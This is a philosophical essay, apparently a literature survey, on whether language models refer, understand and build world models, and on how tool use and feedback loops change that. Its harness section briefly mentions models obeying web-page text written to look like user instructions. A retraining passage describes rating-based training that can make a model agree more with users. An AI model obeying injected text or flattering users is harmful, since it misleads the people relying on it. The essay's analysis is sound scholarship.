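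Cappelen and Dever earlier defended theories of this kind, and they still want philosophers to develop them. But they no longer think a model has to pass such a test before we may say that it refers. We know without a theory of reference that people can use "Paris" to talk about Paris, and any theory that implies otherwise is wrong. Cappelen and Dever apply the same reasoning to ChatGPT. Its users observe that it told them Paris is the capital of France, so it can talk about Paris, and if talking about Paris requires grounding, it must be grounded. They think the observations of hundreds of millions of users easily outweigh what a few theorists conclude from Searle's room or from a similar story about an octopus that taps an undersea cable.

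Cappelen and Dever are right that every theory of reference is more doubtful than the fact that people refer. But "it told me" is weak evidence about who or what is referring. A passenger will also say that the lift told her she was on the third floor. Everyone agrees that the announcement was about the third floor, but hardly anyone thinks the lift, rather than the people who made the recording, referred to it. Cappelen and Dever would point out that ChatGPT answers questions nobody recorded an answer to. That difference is important, but it concerns what the system can do, and explaining why it matters requires some of the theory they hoped to postpone.

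Floridi and colleagues argue, in their paper of December 2025, that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it. They draw a diagram with two routes from a person's question to a claim about the world. On one, the person consults reliable texts and interprets them. On the other, the person writes a prompt, the model produces a string, and the person interprets the string. An answer to a question *h* is sound if

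*P*(AI, *h*) ⊆ *P*(human, *h*)

which means that every claim the person reads in the model's output is also one that a well-informed person could have drawn from the texts. "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin" fails this test. People also have a direct arrow from themselves to the world, for experience, and the model's route has no such arrow. In the terms of the paper, the model learns that humans say Paris is the capital of France and doesn't learn that Paris is the capital of France.

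The diagram makes this view clear but doesn't prove it, because Floridi and colleagues decided where to draw the arrows. They don't add an arrow for a model that sees images, controls a robot or uses tools, because they say a photograph is a representation that people made with a device, a robot processes sensor data, and the result of a tool is just more content. This repeats Searle's answer to the robot and has the same weakness, which is that a human brain also receives only signals, from the eyes and the skin. Gomes and Shyam likewise object that people have no "immaculate" access to the world either. If "experience" means conscious experience, the argument is about consciousness. If it means a causal connection that the system can test by acting, the robot that closed its hand on nothing had that connection.

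Floridi and colleagues have a better argument about responsibility. Someone who writes that snow is white can be asked for reasons and has to withdraw the claim if the reasons turn out to be bad. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, Floridi and colleagues think this accountability is part of meaning something. They deny that a model has it, because the model changes during training without treating the feedback as a reason. This is a real objection to Mandelkern and Linzen, whose argument needs the model to be in some sense a member of the community. But it is less clear that every member has to be accountable in this way. A three-year-old who says "Daddy's in Paris" is talking about Paris, although nobody would hold her responsible for the claim.

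Borrowed meanings can still be meanings. Everyone alive today learned the name "Plato" from other people, yet they can use it to refer to him. Text-trained models can plausibly use words to refer in the same second-hand way. But people also have other words whose use they correct through their own dealings with things, and feedback theorists are right that borrowing can't supply this. If Paris renames a street tomorrow, a model with fixed weights will go on using the old name until someone supplies the new one.

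## Does a model trained only to predict text fall short of understanding?

A person who has just read the name of a Paris street can refer to the street without knowing where it leads. In the same way, a language model's words might refer to things that the model does not understand. Many supporters of feedback accounts think this is true of any model that has only learned to predict text. Their reasons vary, but together they make the following case:

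1. Pretraining gives a model evidence about which words follow which, and no other evidence.
2. That evidence is not enough to learn about the situations the words describe.
3. It is also not enough to learn what makes things happen, because a learner has to act to grasp that.
4. Only an agent with standards of its own can know or understand anything, and a text predictor is not an agent.
5. Understanding a language means taking part in a practice in which people hold one another to account, and a text predictor takes no part in it.

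The premise about agents or the one about language as a practice, if true, would be enough on its own to show that a text predictor does not understand, whatever it learned in training. The other three premises are about what a learner can get from text, which researchers can test.

### An octopus on the telegraph line

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that nobody can learn meaning from text alone. They imagined two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus that has never seen anything on land taps the cable. It is good at statistics and eventually learns to predict how one castaway will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and sends the answers itself. It handles small talk well. When the castaway describes a catapult for throwing coconuts, the octopus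 gets away with general praise, because similar messages usually got that reply. When the castaway writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to suggest.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate by it, which usually concerns something outside language. A collection of text contains only the expressions, and Bender and Koller think a learner can't work out the relation from expressions alone, however many it sees.

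The bear example was also a prediction about machines, and it has not held up. Bender and Koller tried the message on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and got useless continuations. Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller could reply that the internet is full of such advice, whereas the castaways had never discussed bears. That is true, but it means the octopus failed because it had tapped only one cable. If nobody had ever mentioned a bear, it would have failed even if it had understood every word it intercepted.

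The argument about the two sides of a relation is harder to dismiss, though it exaggerates how separate the sides are. What people write about coconuts depends on coconuts, so the writing is evidence about them. William Merrill, Yoav Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied how much a learner could in principle get from such evidence. The learner sees assertions, such as a line in a computer program stating that two expressions have the same value. If each expression has the same value wherever it occurs, the learner can work out which expressions are equivalent. If the value can change with the context, there may be no algorithm that can do this. English is full of expressions like "it" and "over there", so nobody can guarantee that text reveals everything about meaning, but a learner could still learn a great deal from it.

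### Balls, boxes and instrumental knowledge

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, credit language models with a limited kind of knowledge, which they call instrumental knowledge. They define it as the ability to answer a wide range of prompts in ways that are often relevant and roughly true. Models acquire it because ordinary text is full of tasks. For example, "TL;DR" usually comes before a short summary, so a model that picks up on the task of summarising will predict the next words better than one that has learned only grammar.

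People also have what Yildirim and Paul call worldly knowledge. When people answer a question, they use a mental model with the same structure as the things the question is about. Translation may not require such a model. A program could learn which phrases in one language correspond to which in another without having a model of the physical world that underlies both.

In 2023, Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It picked the ball on the box every time. When they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", it picked the cube on the sphere eight times out of ten. Someone who pictured the objects would have given the same answer to both questions. Yildirim and Paul suggest that the model may have compared how plausible the two phrases were, which works less well for rarer phrases. A correct answer from a current model would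 prove little, because the question and its answer have since been published.

Yildirim and Paul think worldly knowledge could arise from text through compression. A model has too few weights to memorise everything it reads in training, so it has to find a shorter description, and a good way to find one is to work out what produced the text. A formula for falling objects takes up much less room than a table of measurements. People who write about falling objects have usually seen some, so a compact model of how things fall would help to predict what they write. But a text can be compressed in many other ways, and Yildirim and Paul admit that it takes "a leap of faith" to suppose that language models find this one. They expect a trade-off, because a detailed model of the physical world takes a lot of computation and most tasks need only a rough one.

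### A board that nobody described

The best-known evidence that prediction can produce a world model comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip the opposing discs they trap. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small network of the same type as GPT on games written as lists of moves. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* explains that the network received 20 million such lists and that nothing in its training indicated there was a board or two players. Li and colleagues generated the games by choosing legal moves at random, so the network had no strategy to imitate.

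After training, only about one in 10,000 of the network's predicted moves was illegal. To find out how the network did this, Li and colleagues trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to predict what was on each square from the activity inside the first. The probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when it was given the activity of an untrained network.

A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also intervened. Partway through the computation, they altered the network's activity so that the probe's output for a disc changed from black to white. The network's predictions then changed to the moves that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network can't simply have been reproducing memorised games. The Othello network therefore passes the kind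 of test that could show that a brain contains representations, in which researchers change a part and check whether behaviour changes to match.

The reason has to do with the way the games were made. When players choose legal moves at random, the earlier moves affect the next one only through the position they led to:

P(next move | all moves so far) = P(next move | board and player to move)

A predictor that tracks the board can discard the rest of the history without losing accuracy. The network learned to track the board without being given it, because the board was the most useful summary available.

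Yildirim and Paul treat this as proof that text prediction can recover what lies behind the data, but they doubt it will work as well for ordinary language. The network saw an enormous number of games from a tiny world whose parts, unlike the contents of a kitchen, can be fully listed, with one token for each square. The evidence they cite from models trained on ordinary language is weaker. Abdou and colleagues compared how similar colour words are inside such models with how similar the colours look to people. The correlation was significant but only about 0.2, even though colours form a simple space and people write about them often. The models were small by today's standards.

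Even in Othello, the network represents the board without having learned anything resembling the game's general rules. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) reports that it updates this representation through many narrow rules. One such rule might flip a particular pair of discs after a move on a particular square, if certain neighbouring squares are occupied. A human player needs only one rule for flipping discs, which applies everywhere on the board.

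### Streets that cross above other streets

A network can predict the next step almost perfectly and still confuse one situation with another. Suppose a driver can turn left or go straight at either of two corners. A network that has to predict only the next turn can treat the corners as the same place without predicting any worse, although the streets beyond them are different.

In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested for such confusions in networks they had trained on turn-by-turn directions for Manhattan taxi rides. Neuroscience News' *Can Language Models Really Understand?* describes their two measures. Sequence compression checks whether a network treats two routes to the same corner alike, since the same turns are possible from there whichever route the taxi took. Sequence distinction checks whether the network distinguishes two routes that end at different corners.

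The networks nearly always gave directions that a driver could follow, yet many did badly on both measures. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by a network's directions, they found streets that don't exist, some at impossible angles and some passing over other streets. Because the implied map was wrong, closing only 1% of the streets cut the accuracy of the directions from nearly 100% to 67%.

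Networks trained on random wandering formed much more accurate maps than networks trained on the fastest routes. Taxis on the fastest routes rarely go down a dead end or double back, so the directions contain little information about large parts of the city. Behavioural cloning has the same weakness, because a record of good driving contains few views from the edge of the lane. The problem in both cases is the choice of data, and an engineer can partly fix it without letting the learner drive.

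Vafa and colleagues went on to test whether a network that predicts well has found the law behind what it predicts. In 2025 they trained one on simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict where the planets would be next with great accuracy. According to Newton, the force between two bodies is proportional to

*m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further to output forces, and then searched for the simplest formula that fitted its answers. The formula made no physical sense, and each new sample of solar systems gave a different one. The network seemed to have learned how to continue orbits and little about why planets follow them. Kepler was in a somewhat similar position. He predicted the planets' positions well by using ellipses, decades before Newton explained the ellipses with a law of force.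 It would be odd to say that Kepler understood nothing about the planets, but there was something important that he did not understand.

*LLMs and World Models, Part 1* gives an example that suggests passive training is not to blame for these failures. A program learned the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks, by playing it, so its own moves determined what appeared on the screen. Yet it failed when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. It seems to have relied on patterns of pixels specific to the original game and to have had no general notion of a paddle or a ball. The Othello network represented the board even though it had only received records of games.

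Experiments on language models also suggest that what a system represents depends on its task. In *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, Li, Cao and Cheung gave models a text-based planning task about moving objects between containers. They distinguished general abstractions, which help predict what will happen next in the task, from goal-oriented ones, which keep only what the planner needs to act. Fine-tuning on the task strengthened the goal-oriented kind at the expense of a full record of the world's state. Active inference theorists say much the same about brains, whose models they think exist to guide action and not mainly to be accurate, though critics may take the result as a sign of shallow learning in language models.

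These studies refute both the claim that a model can never learn from text about the situations behind it and the claim that accurate prediction guarantees a good world model. The networks tested were small or belonged to an older generation of language models, so the studies don't show how much current models have learned about the world.

### When the pattern is the structure

The Othello network and GPT-4 both produce their outputs from regularities in past data, so both are pattern matchers. Calling GPT-4 a pattern matcher therefore doesn't explain what is wrong when it changes its answer because "ball" has been replaced with "sphere".

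They differ in which changes affect the output. Renaming the ball should not change the answer, because nothing about the objects has changed. Closing a street should change the directions only for trips that would have used that street. A system that has learned the structure of a domain gets both kinds of case right, while one that has learned how people usually describe the domain may get both wrong, though it can do very well on familiar questions. Woodward's "what if things had been different?" questions test for the same thing and work equally well on a person, a network or a formula.

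Passing such a test is also a matter of degree. The taxi networks could handle ordinary trips but not closures, and the Othello network could handle boards that no game would produce. A taxi driver who knows a hundred routes by heart but gets lost at the first roadblock is much like the taxi networks. We would say that she understands the routes better than she understands the city, and we could say so without deciding whether she was "merely" matching patterns.

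A critic can still object that pattern matchers tend to learn superficial patterns in a domain when those are enough to reduce the training error. This is a good reason to distrust a high score on familiar questions. But the objection concerns training data and tests, and better data may fix the problem.

### What makes the lights change

In *LLMs don't know anything* (2024), Goddu and the leading enactivists Noë and Thompson replied to Yildirim and Paul that no amount of prediction could lead to a grasp of causes. The three ask the reader to imagine coloured lights appearing on a wall in a repeating sequence of green, yellow and red. Anyone can predict that green will follow red. It takes a different ability to see that a traffic light outside produces the sequence, and that the wall would stay dark without it.

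Goddu and colleagues also object to Yildirim and Paul's term "instrumental." Psychologists use it for what an animal learns when it discovers that its own action has an effect, as when a rat presses a lever and gets food. Goddu and colleagues think this kind of learning gives people the notion of *making* something happen, and that predicting what comes next never could.

The example is right about someone who sees only the lights, but a model trained on text learns from what people write about them. It may have to continue a sentence such as "The council switched off the traffic light for repairs, and that night the wall in her bedroom was...". Having learned that how the wall looks depends on the traffic light helps it predict the next word. Text contains reports of what happened when people intervened, and Lampinen and colleagues showed that a learner can use such records to acquire a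 strategy for finding causes, without acting during training.

Goddu and colleagues appeal to research according to which children develop the concept of a cause from experience of "our own and others' goal-directed actions". Including others' actions weakens their case, because a child can watch someone flip a switch without flipping it herself. They can reply that the child already knows from her own life what it is to do something. This may well be how human children learn about causes, but it doesn't follow that there is no other way. To show that, they would have to identify a question about causes that a text predictor could never answer, and they don't identify one in the letter.

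*Generating meaning*, a 2024 paper by Pezzulo, Parr, Cisek, Clark and Friston, makes a more cautious argument for action, based on active inference. It compares brains with generative AI systems because both learn to predict their inputs. A living organism, however, has to predict and control the sensory consequences of its actions. Each action tests its model, and it can choose the action that tests the model best. The paper argues that this contact with the world is essential for genuine understanding to develop.

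Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, add a mechanism that helps animals distinguish effects they have produced from events that would have happened anyway. When the image on the retina slides to the left, either the eye or the world may have moved. The brain can tell which because it keeps a copy of its own motor command, known as a corollary discharge. Nothing in the pretraining text results from the model's output, so a model that has only been through pretraining has no means of learning which of the things it encounters are its own doing. This is a serious limitation for a system that is going to act, but it seems less important for understanding tides or the French Revolution, which human readers also did not cause.

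The 2025 article also concedes, as Goddu and colleagues would not, that agency "may be unnecessary" if datasets are large and varied enough to cover every relevant contingency. The main concern it raises about this route is that a system that learns only from what people produce can't get beyond what people know and express. This argument needs some qualification, since a reader can combine facts that no single writer has put together. But combining facts doesn't produce a measurement that nobody has taken, and people leave out much of what they know when they write.

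### What people leave out

Qihui Xu and colleagues compared human ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models in a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Some ratings had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant a thing is. Others covered how much people experience it by sight, smell or touch, or how much they use a foot, a hand or the mouth when dealing with it. The models' ratings matched people's closely on the non-sensory measures, less closely on the sensory ones and least closely on the movement ones. Models that had also learned from images were closer to people on vision-related ratings.

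The gap is widest where people learn through their own bodies, as a feedback theorist would expect. But the improvement from images involved no action by the model, so it is evidence that models need more kinds of data, not specifically that they need a feedback loop. The results also may not hold for newer models, since those in the study are several generations old.

Such a gap does not show how much understanding a model lacks. The blind adults Kim and colleagues studied lacked some facts about the colours of animals but could reason about the colours of invented objects. Similarly, a model that misjudges how much people use their feet when they dance may lack facts about dancing, but it may still be able to say what would happen if one partner stepped on the other's dress. Ratings measure missing facts better than they measure failures of reasoning.

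The rating task is also odd because people rate their own experience, while a model, which has no feet, can only estimate what people would answer. Poor estimates show that the model is a poor judge of human experience in that respect. But even if its estimates were perfect, hardly any enactivist would conclude that it knew what dancing is like.

### Maps, guide dogs and agents

Much of the argument in the letter by Goddu and colleagues does not depend on what a model can learn. They write that a map does not know the way home and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. People built both as models for their own purposes, and it is the person using the map who has the destination and the knowledge. Because a language model is also a model and a tool, they conclude that it knows nothing and that even calling it ignorant would be a mistake.

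Being a tool doesn't rule out having knowledge. People breed and train guide dogs and use them to get around, and a guide dog may know the way home very well. Goddu and colleagues would surely reply that a dog, unlike a map, has needs and goals of its own. But then their argument depends on whether the system is an agent, not on whether someone uses it as a tool.

A model may share some properties of the thing it models and lack others, so calling a system a model does not settle whether it understands. A program that models the Watt governor, for example, can still govern an engine. *The Problem of Meaning*, a paper on active inference, proposes that an artificial agent could have a standard of its own if it worked to minimise expected free energy, which is roughly how far it expects its future sensations to depart from those it prefers or can predict. The paper also considers the objection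 that such a machine might lack autonomy because it is only a *model* of an autonomous agent. If that objection is sound, letting an AI system act would not make it autonomous, and the feedback between the system and its surroundings would be irrelevant to the argument.

*Incorporating Machine-Others* (Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2026) reports that Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros assess language models against three conditions for being an agent. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings through its own activity, have its own norms, and be the source of its interactions by regulating its exchanges with the environment rather than only undergoing them. Barandiaran and Almendros find that current generative systems do not meet these conditions. Such a system depends on people to build and maintain it, and the loss function that shaped it came from outside. Cuffari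 and colleagues call its output purpose-structured, because the text has the form of something written for a purpose, but they deny that the system is purposeful.

Results about boards, streets or orbits can't be evidence against this premise. Suppose researchers found a perfect model of Newtonian physics inside a text predictor and showed that the predictor used it to answer every question correctly. Someone who holds that only agents understand could accept the finding and still deny that the system understands physics. Evidence can help determine whether a system meets the three conditions, but it can't show that understanding requires them.

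The requirement fits ordinary usage, since we don't normally say that a textbook understands chemistry. But that may be because a textbook can't answer a question its author didn't foresee. Until recently, everything we knew of that could answer new questions was a living agent, so ordinary usage didn't need to separate agency from the ability to answer new questions. If we reserve "understanding" for agents, we need another word for what separates a text predictor with a coherent map from one without. Yildirim and Paul's "worldly knowledge" could serve. Whichever word we choose, the difference would matter just as much to a passenger relying on the model for directions.

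### Standing in a conversation

In *Large Models of What?* (2024), Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann object to the assumption, implied by the phrase "language model", that language is a finished thing someone could collect and model. They argue that language is something people do together, with bodies and with something to lose. One of their examples is "algospeak", the code words people invent to get round automatic moderation on social media, such as "unalive" for "kill". A new code word works only while other people understand it and the moderation software does not detect it, and a user who misjudges this may lose an account or an audience. A model can later learn "unalive" from what people wrote, but it was never in the position of the people who needed the word.

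In their 2026 paper on grounded world models, Pezzulo and colleagues make the related claim that, for people, meaning and the ability to communicate both rest on models of how the world works. Communication depends on such models because knowing what to say to whom requires a model of how the social world works. This claim is easier to test than Birhane and McGann's view. A text predictor might learn a model of the social world from novels and message boards, and researchers could test for it as they did for a model of the Othello board.

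Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that behavioral tests cannot settle whether a model understands. Like Floridi and colleagues, he follows Brandom in treating an assertion as a commitment that the speaker has to answer for. On this view, only the people in a conversation with a language model have this responsibility. They decide whether its output is correct, and they answer for what they do with it. Some experiments suggest that models have a limited and unreliable ability to report on their own internal states. Fenoglio replies that these reports are effects of the states and not commitments. His criterion is a position within a practice, and he writes that "No behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion". He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

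Many things do depend on a person's position. A brain scan or a law exam couldn't show whether a woman is a judge, because being a judge depends on an appointment. Fenoglio is probably right that taking responsibility for a claim is similar. But the woman understood the law before she was appointed and will still understand it after she retires, so a person can have the understanding without the position. Fenoglio treats whether models understand as a secondary question. His argument counts against text predictors only if we add the premise that a system must hold a position among a language's speakers to understand the language.

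The case of an eavesdropper makes that premise look doubtful. A spy who listens through a wall makes no assertions to the people on the other side and owes them no reasons, yet she may understand every word. Birhane and McGann would say that she learned the language by taking part in conversations elsewhere, which is true of every human spy. The octopus was also an eavesdropper, but it had never taken part in a conversation. Whether it could have come to understand the castaways depends on how much it could learn from the text sent over the cable.

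## What changes when a language model acts and gets feedback?

The octopus could only read and send messages. Many language models now also run programs, search the web and operate other software, and what they do changes what they read next. Critics who say such a system lacks feedback therefore have to specify which feedback they mean. The same weights can be part of several feedback loops, each of which corrects something different.

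### Six loops

| Loop | What the system senses | Standard of comparison | What the loop can correct | Time per cycle | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | The text so far, including its own last token | None needed | Earlier text, if later text revises it | A fraction of a second | No |
| Conversation | The user's reply | What the user wanted | The next answer | Seconds to days | No |
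| Tool loop | The result of an action, such as an error message | The task and any tests | The next action | Seconds to hours | No |
| Reinforcement learning | A score for each attempt | The usual score for such attempts | How likely similar attempts are | Minutes or more | Yes |
| Retraining on deployment data | Records of use, such as ratings | The developer's idea of a good answer | The next version of the model | Weeks to months | Yes |
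| Robot with a vision-language-action model | Camera images, often joint positions | The instruction | The next movement | A fraction of a second | Usually not |

The next-token loop has no built-in reference value, but it can still correct mistakes. A model working out 17 × 24 might write 398, check the answer by adding 340 and 68, and change it to 408. This kind of check can expose a contradiction in the text, but it can't reveal that Paris has renamed a street, because the loop receives no new information from Paris.

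In a conversation, the user usually compares the result with what they wanted. For example, someone asks for a shorter letter, finds the result curt, and asks the model to add a friendly sentence. In Powers's terms, the user controls how the letter reads, and the model is part of the means of control, like the stick in the cursor task. The roles are less clear when the model first asks who the letter is for, because it is seeking input to guide its own next step.

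Retraining on deployment data is the slowest loop, and it involves many people. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) describes models, people and institutions as shaping one another's values in recursive loops. Such a loop can produce positive feedback, which amplifies a tendency instead of correcting it. If users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, developers who train on those ratings may get a model that agrees more, which may make the users surer of their views.

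A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction in words and produces movements. It usually sends target positions to motor controllers, which run much faster than the model and hold each joint at its target. Powers proposed the same arrangement for animals, in which the output of a higher loop sets the reference values of lower ones. Many of these models issue a short series of movements at a time. The model then runs in open loop, without adjusting the movements to their results, until it uses a new image.

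### Repairing a program

In a tool loop, ordinary software called the harness surrounds the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for the code that builds the prompts, calls the tools, keeps track of the state and starts the next cycle without waiting for a person.

Suppose a user asks for a function that takes a date and returns the same day of the next month, or the last day if the next month is too short. The user supplies four tests. A current model would probably get this right at once, so imagine a clumsy one that needs four versions:

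| Date given | Right answer | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2026 | 15 April 2026 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 15 December 2026 | 15 January 2027 | Error: no month 13 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 31 January 2026 | 28 February 2026 | Error: no such day | Error: no such day | Pass | Pass |
| 31 January 2028 | 29 February 2028 | Error: no such day | Error: no such day | Wrong: 28 February | Pass |

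Version 1 adds one to the number of the month. The model outputs the code with a request to run the tests. The harness saves the code, runs it and adds the results to the context, including the message about month 13. The model then runs on this longer text and produces version 2, which turns December into January of the following year. Version 3 looks up the length of the new month in a list that gives February 28 days. Version 4 gives February an extra day every fourth year.

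The number of failed tests falls from three to zero, so the loop reduces an error. In the cursor task, the sign of the error showed which way to push. Here, "three tests failed" doesn't show what to change, and even the message about month 13 shows only where to look. The repair comes from the model's weights. Programmers have made this mistake many times and written about how they fixed it, so the model's training text contains many examples of the repair. Fixing the program takes both this pattern matching and the feedback.

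The loop also lets the system detect its own errors. If the model expected version 3 to pass, the failed fourth test shows that the prediction was wrong, much as signals from the fingertips of Bickhard's robot show that there is no mug to hold. But the loop controls only what it senses. Version 4 wrongly treats 2100 as a leap year, so 31 January 2100 gives a date that doesn't exist. All four tests still pass, so the agent stops with the error in place, like the thermostat with a lamp under its sensor.

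Memory of earlier attempts matters a great deal. If a harness passed on only the latest program and the latest message, the model would have no record of what it had already tried. It might fix one failing test by undoing the fix for another, and keep alternating between the two versions. A record of earlier attempts serves some of the same purpose as the accumulated error in an integral controller.

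The harness also labels text by its source. A pretrained model has no way to learn which events it caused, but in a tool loop these labels separate the model's commands from their results. They are a rough substitute for the copy of the motor command that the brain keeps. They can fail, for instance when the model obeys text on a web page that was written to look like an instruction from the user.

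### From a score to a change in the weights

None of the four versions changed the model, so next week it may start again from version 1. The experience lasts only if the harness saves notes or the developer trains the model on such attempts.

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task and something scores each one. Training then changes the weights by an amount proportional to

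(*R* − *b*) × (the direction that makes this attempt more likely)

where *R* is the attempt's score and *b* is the average score of the group. Suppose two of eight attempts pass all the tests and score 1, while the other six score 0. The average is 0.25. Training makes each successful attempt more likely, with a strength of 0.75, and each failed one less likely, with a strength of 0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

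So *b* is a standard of comparison but not a reference value. The procedure does not try to hold the score at the average, and the average rises as the model improves. Rafiee and Sutton draw a related distinction between control systems, which measure how close they are to a target now, and reinforcement learning, which evaluates a course of behaviour by what it led to. Evaluating behaviour by its results suits tasks in which a useful step first makes things look worse, such as breaking a working program to reorganise it. But it is crude, because the score arrives at the end and a successful attempt gets credit for its useless steps too.

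### The era of experience

In 2025 David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argued that AI systems should learn mainly from such interaction and much less from human text. They expect an "era of experience". TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* describes how they divide the field's history into an era of simulation, which included the Go program AlphaGo, an era of human data, which began with GPT-3, and an era of experience, which began in 2024 with Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, Sutton was blunter in person and predicted that people will one day see language models as a "momentary fixation of the world".

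Antonelli (2025), in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience*, reproduces the essay's list of four changes. Agents will live in long streams of experience instead of short exchanges. They will act on and observe an environment directly, rather than through human dialogue alone. Their rewards will come from what happens in that environment, not from what people judge beforehand. They will also plan and reason about their experience instead of reasoning only in human terms.

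The third change makes a clear difference in practice. A rater who reads a recipe can reward it for sounding good, but if someone bakes the cake, the reward can depend on whether it rose. If the rater wrongly believes that a cake needs twice the baking powder, training on the ratings will push the model towards that mistake, while training on the baking results can correct it. Results also help with a problem about the content of a model's states, because human ratings don't settle whether those states track the truth or only what people accept. Rewards from the environment favour the truth where the two differ, but only on matters the environment can check.

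AlphaProof is an interesting choice for the start of the era because it has no body and its environment is software. It did well enough for a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad after what Silver and Sutton call "continual interaction with a formal proving system", which checks whether each step of a proof follows. The checker detects faulty steps and a trained network looks for repairs, two functions that a feedback diagram of a mathematician would leave unexplained. This is good evidence that feedback can help with abstract thought, but it doesn't support the idea that feedback could replace computation, because programs perform both functions.

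The clumsy coding agent has about half of what Silver and Sutton list. Its actions have effects in a real file system, and its tests don't depend on anyone's opinion of the code. But its stream of experience ends with the conversation unless somebody saves it, and it reasons mostly with words and methods it got from people.

### Who sets the standard?

Sutton returned to the subject in a May 2026 paper with Banafsheh Rafiee, which compares kinds of AI by whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and whether it sets its own criteria for success. In their view, supervised learning fails on both counts, because people supply the right answers and the system can't tell how it is doing without those answers. A controller keeps track of its own success from moment to moment, and a reinforcement learner can also evaluate the later effects of its actions. In both cases someone else still sets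 the criteria, through a target or a reward function.

This is why Rafiee and Sutton say that reinforcement learning resembles enactivism but don't call the two equivalent. They mention methods that reduce outside control. A system with intrinsic motivation, for example, might receive a reward for getting better at predicting its surroundings. A robot with such a reward could choose to shake a rattle while it is still learning what rattles do, and leave it alone once it can predict the noise. Although nobody would have told the robot to care about rattles, somebody would still have decided to reward it for learning, so Rafiee and Sutton conclude that full autonomy in the enactive sense remains unrealised.

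Rafiee and Sutton class language models with supervised learning because these models can't evaluate their outputs without relying on external signals. The coding agent does rely on the test runner, but a carpenter also relies on a spirit level to check a shelf. The answer to Rafiee and Sutton's first question depends on whether the system seeks out the signal and acts on it, and an agent that writes its own tests does both. The answer to their second question is the same as before, since the user decided what the function should do. But a cook can have the goal of making an omelette even though a customer ordered it, so the user's decision doesn't by itself show that the agent lacks the goal.

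Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether a software agent with tools counts as embodied or whether embodiment requires a robot's body. They also ask which benchmarks could distinguish skilful engagement from reproducing patterns.

### Robots that learned language first

In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo and colleagues argue that current robots learn language and physical experience in the wrong order. Their example is a robot asked to pass a cup and to be careful because it is fragile. A child has dropped and broken things before she learns the word "fragile", so she connects the word to something she already knows. Several vision-language-action models start from a language model trained on a lot of text about fragile cups, and developers then have to connect the word to forces on a gripper.

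AI developers start with text partly for practical reasons. Text is compact and abundant, and present hardware processes it efficiently, whereas experience of movement is continuous and expensive to collect. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that the success of language-centred models may partly reflect these advantages. A robot that was trained passively can still be active in use. If it moves its own camera, it selects what it sees next, but as long as its weights stay fixed, what it has learned still comes from examples its developers selected.

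They concede that nobody yet knows which features of animal learning are essential and which are accidents of evolution. They also accept that active and passive learning may converge on similar representations of some domains, such as space. If that happened, the order of learning would affect how quickly or efficiently a system came to understand space more than whether it came to understand it at all.

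Robots built in the supposedly wrong order already do useful work. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts correctly 96% of the time on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz. It still fails on one part in 25. If the failures were independent, it would sort 25 parts in a row without an error only about 36% of the time.

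The figure is hard to interpret without the number of parts, the range of shapes, and a rule for counting parts that the robot drops and picks up again. A production line also makes the robot's task easier, as the painted blocks did for Shakey, because the parts and the lighting stay much the same. Powers's test, which disturbs the thing the robot is supposed to control, would be more informative for the dispute about feedback. An experimenter could slide a part sideways just as the gripper comes down. A robot that follows the part is correcting its movement as it goes, while one that closes on the empty spot was only repeating a movement that usually works.

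### What tool feedback does for words

Tools give a language model feedback from the world, which the octopus lacked. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that an agent that deletes a file can no longer open it, so it gets feedback on its use of words such as "file" and "delete". They write that this "weakens the premise of the octopus argument", since it provides the kind of connection between perception and action that sceptics had asked for.

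A file is a real thing, stored in a physical state of a disk, and it is what the word "file" refers to. That is a reply to anyone who objects that a file is only more symbols. An agent that works with files deals with them about as directly as anyone can. The tool loop helps much less with a word like "coconut", because a search returns only more text about coconuts.

Van Duijn and colleagues caution that the feedback mostly reaches the model as text in its context window, and that it affects the weights only if developers use the agent's records for further training. They add that the agent has nothing physical at stake and that, as far as they know, nobody has tested whether acting changes the model's internal representations. They sort the evidence about machine cognition into three kinds: what a system does, what information its internal activity carries, and whether the system uses that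 information. For agents they could study in interaction, they found some evidence of the first kind and almost none of the other two.

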